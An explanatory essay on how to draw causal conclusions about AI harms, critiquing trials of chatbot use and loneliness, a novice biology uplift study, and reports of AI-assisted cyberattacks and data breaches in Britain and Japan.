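Many people worry that chatbots make their users lonely and dependent. To test this, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). Seven of the researchers worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and four at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

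The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three ways of chatting (text, a neutral voice or a more emotional voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any topic). They didn't assign how long people chatted. People averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but individual averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes.

People who chatted longer were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot emotionally. Fang and colleagues controlled for how lonely each person was at the start, so the link isn't just lonely people chatting more from the first day. But people can also become lonelier during the study for other reasons. A woman whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and, with nobody to talk to in the evenings, spend longer with ChatGPT. Her data would look the same as if the chatbot had made her lonely. Because nobody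 randomised the amount of use, the trial is no better than a survey on this question.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Over the four weeks, participants on average became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but the researchers warn that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Even the comparison between voice and text is less reliable than it looks. Fang and colleagues found that people using the neutral voice ended up 0.04 points less lonely than people using text, on a scale from 1 to 4, after controlling for time spent chatting. But voice led people to chat longer, 5.6 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, so voice and text users with the same chatting time are different kinds of people. Suppose voice has no effect on loneliness, but each extra daily minute of chatting goes with 0.03 points more loneliness because lonelier people chat longer. Someone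 who chats for 5.6 minutes by voice would have chatted for only 4.4 by text. That person would look 1.2 × 0.03 = 0.036 points less lonely than text users who chat for 5.6 minutes, which is nearly the whole estimated benefit. Comparing everyone given voice with everyone given text, however long they chatted, avoids this bias.

The random assignment also cannot serve as an instrument for time spent, because a friendly voice may affect loneliness in ways other than lengthening conversations, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

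### Giving up AI for two weeks

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomised AI use by paying people to stop. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and randomly asked about half to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

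Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after the trial ended, the gap was 0.16. The 14-day group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, but their general mood and working hours did not clearly change. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the researchers doubt that it had been replacing friends directly and think it had been replacing small occasions for contact, such as asking a relative for a recipe. In about 8 percent of the 14-day group's written answers, participants mentioned asking people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. In 42 percent, they reported little or no change in their social lives.

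Stopping had about the same effect whatever people's daily chatbot use had been. If long hours with a chatbot caused loneliness, the heaviest users should have gained most. Their results make it more likely that much of the link between heavy use and loneliness in the MIT and OpenAI trial came from lonely people chatting more. People who had held their accounts longest did gain more from stopping, which could mean that the effects of AI build up over years, or that early adopters of ChatGPT differ from later ones.

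The 0.10 estimate needs some caution. The standard error was about 0.045, so an estimate below about 0.09 wouldn't have been statistically significant. When a true effect is small, it tends to reach significance only in trials where chance has enlarged the estimate. Participants also knew what the researchers had asked of them, and loneliness was self-reported. Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group said they were using AI much less than the one-day group, but the ChatGPT records of those who shared them showed no clear difference. Some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers expected about their AI use, and possibly about loneliness too.

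The 14-day group was also more likely to complete the final survey (86 percent, compared with 74 percent of the one-day group), perhaps because its members could earn an $80 bonus and the others $5.71. The extra people who stayed make up about 14 percent of the 14-day group's finishers. To produce the whole effect, their loneliness would have had to fall by about 0.7 standard deviations more than other people's (0.10 / 0.14). That is unlikely, but a smaller difference could account for part of the effect.

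The trial leaves out people who refused to stop using AI, as METR's later trial did. The researchers screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and found 2,895 who would give up AI for $40 a week. The people most dependent on a chatbot are probably the least willing to give it up. Only about 3 percent of the participants' conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection, so the trial is weak evidence about people who treat a chatbot as a companion.

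*Living with AI Companions* (2026) studies those users and reports that sustained companionship with an AI predicts lower well-being, through less contact with other people. But losing touch with friends may itself make people unhappy and lead them to use an AI companion. Repeating the abstention trial with companion app users would give much better evidence, if the payment were high enough to attract the most attached users.

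### Harm to one user in a hundred

An average effect near zero can hide serious harm. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reviews earlier research in which AI companions comforted some isolated people, while heavy, dependent use seemed to make others lonelier, especially those with little human support. Suppose a chatbot makes 99 percent of its users 0.02 points less lonely and the other 1 percent 1 point lonelier. The average change in loneliness is about −0.01, a slight improvement.

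The same problem arises with severe but rare harms. Suppose that 1 percent of users are susceptible to a breakdown, that using the chatbot raises their risk by 20 percentage points, and that it does nothing to anyone else. The average risk rises by only 0.2 points:

0.01 × 20 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.2

Suppose 1 percent of people are susceptible, and using a chatbot raises their risk of a breakdown by 20 percentage points. A trial of 1,000 people would include about ten susceptible people. If half the participants got the chatbot, about five of the ten would be among them, and the expected number of extra breakdowns would be 5 × 0.20 = 1. If 2 percent of people have a breakdown in any case, each half of the trial would have about ten, and chance alone would often change that number by three, so the trial could not detect the one extra case. Among ten million users, the same average increase of 0.2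 percentage points would mean 20,000 extra breakdowns.

A bigger trial would help, but identifying the susceptible people would help far more. The table shows roughly how many participants a trial needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the harm, if everyone's risk is 2 percent without the chatbot.

| Who takes part | Risk with the chatbot | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users, 1% of them susceptible | 2.2% | 160,000 |
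| People picked by a questionnaire, 20% of them susceptible | 6% | 750 |
| Susceptible people only | 22% | 75 |

Even a crude questionnaire would make the trial about 200 times smaller. But researchers would first need to know what makes people susceptible, and they can't ethically give a vulnerable person something they expect to do harm. They can instead ask vulnerable people who already use a chatbot to stop or cut down, as Zhao and colleagues did with ordinary users. A chatbot company could also run the largest trial by giving a new safeguard to a random half of its users first. It would need a way to learn about breakdowns, which its own records might not show.

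### Novices in a biology laboratory

A minority of users matters even more when the harm falls on other people. Governments and AI companies fear that AI could help someone without expert training do dangerous biological work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this risk, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned about half to use the web and leading AI models, and the rest to use the web alone. The participants worked for eight weeks, without human help, on laboratory tasks that stood in for the skills of concern. The judges didn't know who had used AI.

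Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 in the web-only group (6.6 percent). The researchers included everyone they had randomised and counted the 25 who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures, so drop-out didn't reintroduce selection bias. Four people in the web-only group admitted to using AI occasionally, too few to matter much.

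The trial had only nine successes, so it can't distinguish between very different effects. The ratio of the two success rates has a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate with AI. The researchers later pooled results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For a harm this serious, the upper end of the interval matters more than the lack of a significant difference.

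The larger problem is that the participants were unlikely to resemble the people of concern. About 81 percent were undergraduates, and all had volunteered for a supervised study, whereas people who intend harm would select themselves for a different reason. If one person in 100,000 would ever attempt such harm, a trial of 153 volunteers would almost certainly include none of them.

Those few might gain more from AI than the volunteers did, because they might know what to ask or spend years on it instead of eight weeks. They might also gain less, if they already had the skills. Workplace studies don't settle this. The customer-support assistant helped novices most, while METR's early trial found that AI slowed down experienced programmers on their own projects. Researchers could recruit people with different amounts of training to see how AI's effect changes with experience, but they can't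 randomise motive. A trial like this measures what AI adds to an ordinary person's ability, so a risk estimate has to assume how far that result applies to someone determined.

The result also ages quickly because it describes the models of mid-2025, and AI companies had released stronger ones by the time it appeared in February 2026.

### Attackers who would have attacked anyway

A company can lose its customers' data to an AI-assisted attack without using any AI itself, so researchers have to count attacks or victims.

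Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI, but gave no number. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, summarises the agency's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Attackers were using software that security testers had designed for authorised break-ins. Its AI agents search a system for weaknesses and exploit them. The attackers ran it on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. The weaknesses were old, but the agents found them faster and more cheaply than people could.

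This is good evidence that AI-assisted attacks happen, because the software is noisy and investigators can recognise it in individual cases. It is weaker evidence of how much harm AI has added, because some of the attackers would otherwise have attacked by hand. Suppose a country had 100 attacks in August, all by hand, and 110 in November, of which 50 used AI. Attacks using AI would have risen by 50, but total attacks by only 10.

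Investigators probably catch a larger share of noisy attacks than of quiet ones. If the next generation of tools is stealthier, which the NCSC considers possible, the number of known AI attacks could fall while the true number rises.

Other reports from 2026 give a mixed picture of the total harm. In May, GAIL (2026), an AI research centre at the University of Edinburgh, published research finding that cybercriminals were experimenting with AI but seemed to gain little from it. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Six weeks later, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still hadn't seen one. The NCSC then reported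 a rise going back to September.

These statements could all be correct. Attackers may have switched to AI without attacking much more often, and victims may take weeks to notice a break-in. Alternatively, attacks may have risen that autumn but appeared in the totals only later.

### 830 reports in 16 days

Japan has published numbers. Companies there must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of Nippon.com, and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) give the commission's preliminary figures:

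| Period | Breach reports | Reports a day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

Reports had been rising since the summer, but a steady trend can't explain a fivefold jump in the daily rate within a month, so something must have changed in October. The timing fits the NCSC's account, and *Double Trouble* states that many of the breaches probably involved AI. But like Stone's before-and-after study of cotton villages, the count has no comparison group, and other things changed in the same weeks.

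Companies' reporting of attacks may have changed. On 12 October, four days before the count ended, *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Japan's ruling party was warning of "a state of emergency in cyber space". A company that read such warnings might search its records, find a break-in from July and report it in October. The commission would then count an old attack as part of the new wave.

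One attack can also produce many reports. On 13 November, hackers broke into KARTE, a service that the firm Plaid runs for other businesses, and about 2,200 companies suffered data breaches, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company filed its own report, that attack alone would add more reports than the 2,094 the commission received from April to mid-October. A research firm's count of breaches at such suppliers, cited in the same article, rose from under 10 a month until the summer to 52 in November. A handful of attacks on shared suppliers could therefore look like a national surge. The total of 260 million people, twice Japan's population, also counts many people more than once. But the figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so in that respect they are too low.

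The reports also don't establish which attacks used AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that evidence of attackers using AI comes mainly from incident reports and threat intelligence, which rarely show with confidence whether AI or something else caused a trend. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tried to judge whether AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms were becoming more harmful. Breaches at large organisations had fallen while breaches across the sector had risen by about 40 percent, and no source recorded how far AI was involved. Its researchers thought AI-enabled attacks had probably increased, but they declined to classify the trend in harm. That seems right. Japan's figures also don't record how far AI was involved.

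### Projecting the old trend

Researchers can improve on a simple before-and-after count by projecting the earlier trend. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, did this with 464 million reports of malicious internet addresses and 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams, from about a year before and a year after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Their method, called interrupted time series, fits this model:

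reports in period t = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after release + β₃ × time since release + chance

β₁ is the trend before the release, β₂ is any sudden jump at the release, and β₃ is any change in the trend afterwards. Suppose reports were rising by 10 a month and stood at 200 at the release. The old trend predicts 320 a year later. If the true figure is 400, the method attributes the extra 80 to the release.

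Luu and Samuel conclude that generative AI is associated with more malicious activity. But their method counts the effects of anything else that changed around ChatGPT's release as effects of ChatGPT. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before the release, which could easily have changed how many scams people encountered and how many they reported. Luu and Samuel acknowledge that a control series, meaning a similar count that AI shouldn't affect, would strengthen the design.

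The method also requires a date when AI arrived. ChatGPT's release provides one, although criminals didn't all start using it that day. Japan's October surge has no such date, because attackers had been getting better models and better attack software for months.

### Comparing targets

Some organisations are more exposed to AI-assisted attacks than others, so the less exposed ones can serve as the missing comparison group. According to the NCSC, AI can find in minutes a forgotten password key or an unprotected connection that might once have gone unnoticed for years. If AI is behind the surge, breaches through such weaknesses should have risen more than breaches that AI does little to help, such as data theft by employees.

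In this invented example, the figures are breaches a month per 1,000 companies:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with forgotten keys or open connections | 2 | 8 | +6 |
| Other companies | 1 | 2 | +1 |

Difference-in-differences gives an estimate of 6 − 1 = 5 breaches caused by AI at the exposed companies. If public alarm made all companies report 1 more breach, that increase would cancel out. But if the alarm doubled reporting everywhere, the exposed companies would have gone from 2 breaches to 4 without any AI, and the estimate should be 4. Researchers would have to justify assuming either an equal increase or a proportional one, perhaps by checking how reported breaches changed in the two groups during earlier alarms.

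Exposed companies are also easier targets for human attackers, so a new criminal gang working by hand would hit them hardest too, and a researcher using this method would wrongly attribute the attacks to AI. The comparison is more convincing if it uses weaknesses that are tedious for people to find but easy for software, because a gang without AI would have little reason to concentrate on those.

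Attackers can also switch targets. If AI leads them to give up on well-protected companies and go after exposed ones, breaches fall in the first group and rise in the second, so the difference between the groups overstates the total harm. Researchers have to add up the victims in both groups to see whether the total has risen.

Staggered releases are less useful here than for workplace tools, because a new model usually reaches attackers everywhere at once. But attack software may gain the ability to exploit different products at different times. If an update in October added a way into one brand of email server and an update in December added a way into another, companies with the second brand could serve as the comparison group until December. However, the makers of attack software would probably add a method soon after a flaw becomes public, just when human attackers also start using it.

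Defenders can run randomised trials of their own security measures. The NCSC believes that good basic security would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. A government could test this by offering to scan companies for forgotten keys in random order, then comparing breaches at companies already scanned with those at companies still waiting. Randomising whole industries or regions would be better than randomising individual companies, since attackers who fail at one company may try a similar or nearby one. The trial would measure the value of the scans, not the harm done by AI, but that may be more useful to a government deciding how to protect companies.

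Researchers could also count attacks directly instead of relying on victims' reports. They could put decoy computers on the internet, give each a randomly chosen weakness, and record who breaks in and how. Public alarm wouldn't change the count, and one attack on a supplier couldn't produce 2,200 reports. If attacks on decoys with tedious, hard-to-find weaknesses rose much faster than attacks on the others, AI would be the likely reason. But decoys mainly attract attackers who scan the internet indiscriminately, so they would miss a gang that picks one company and studies it for months.
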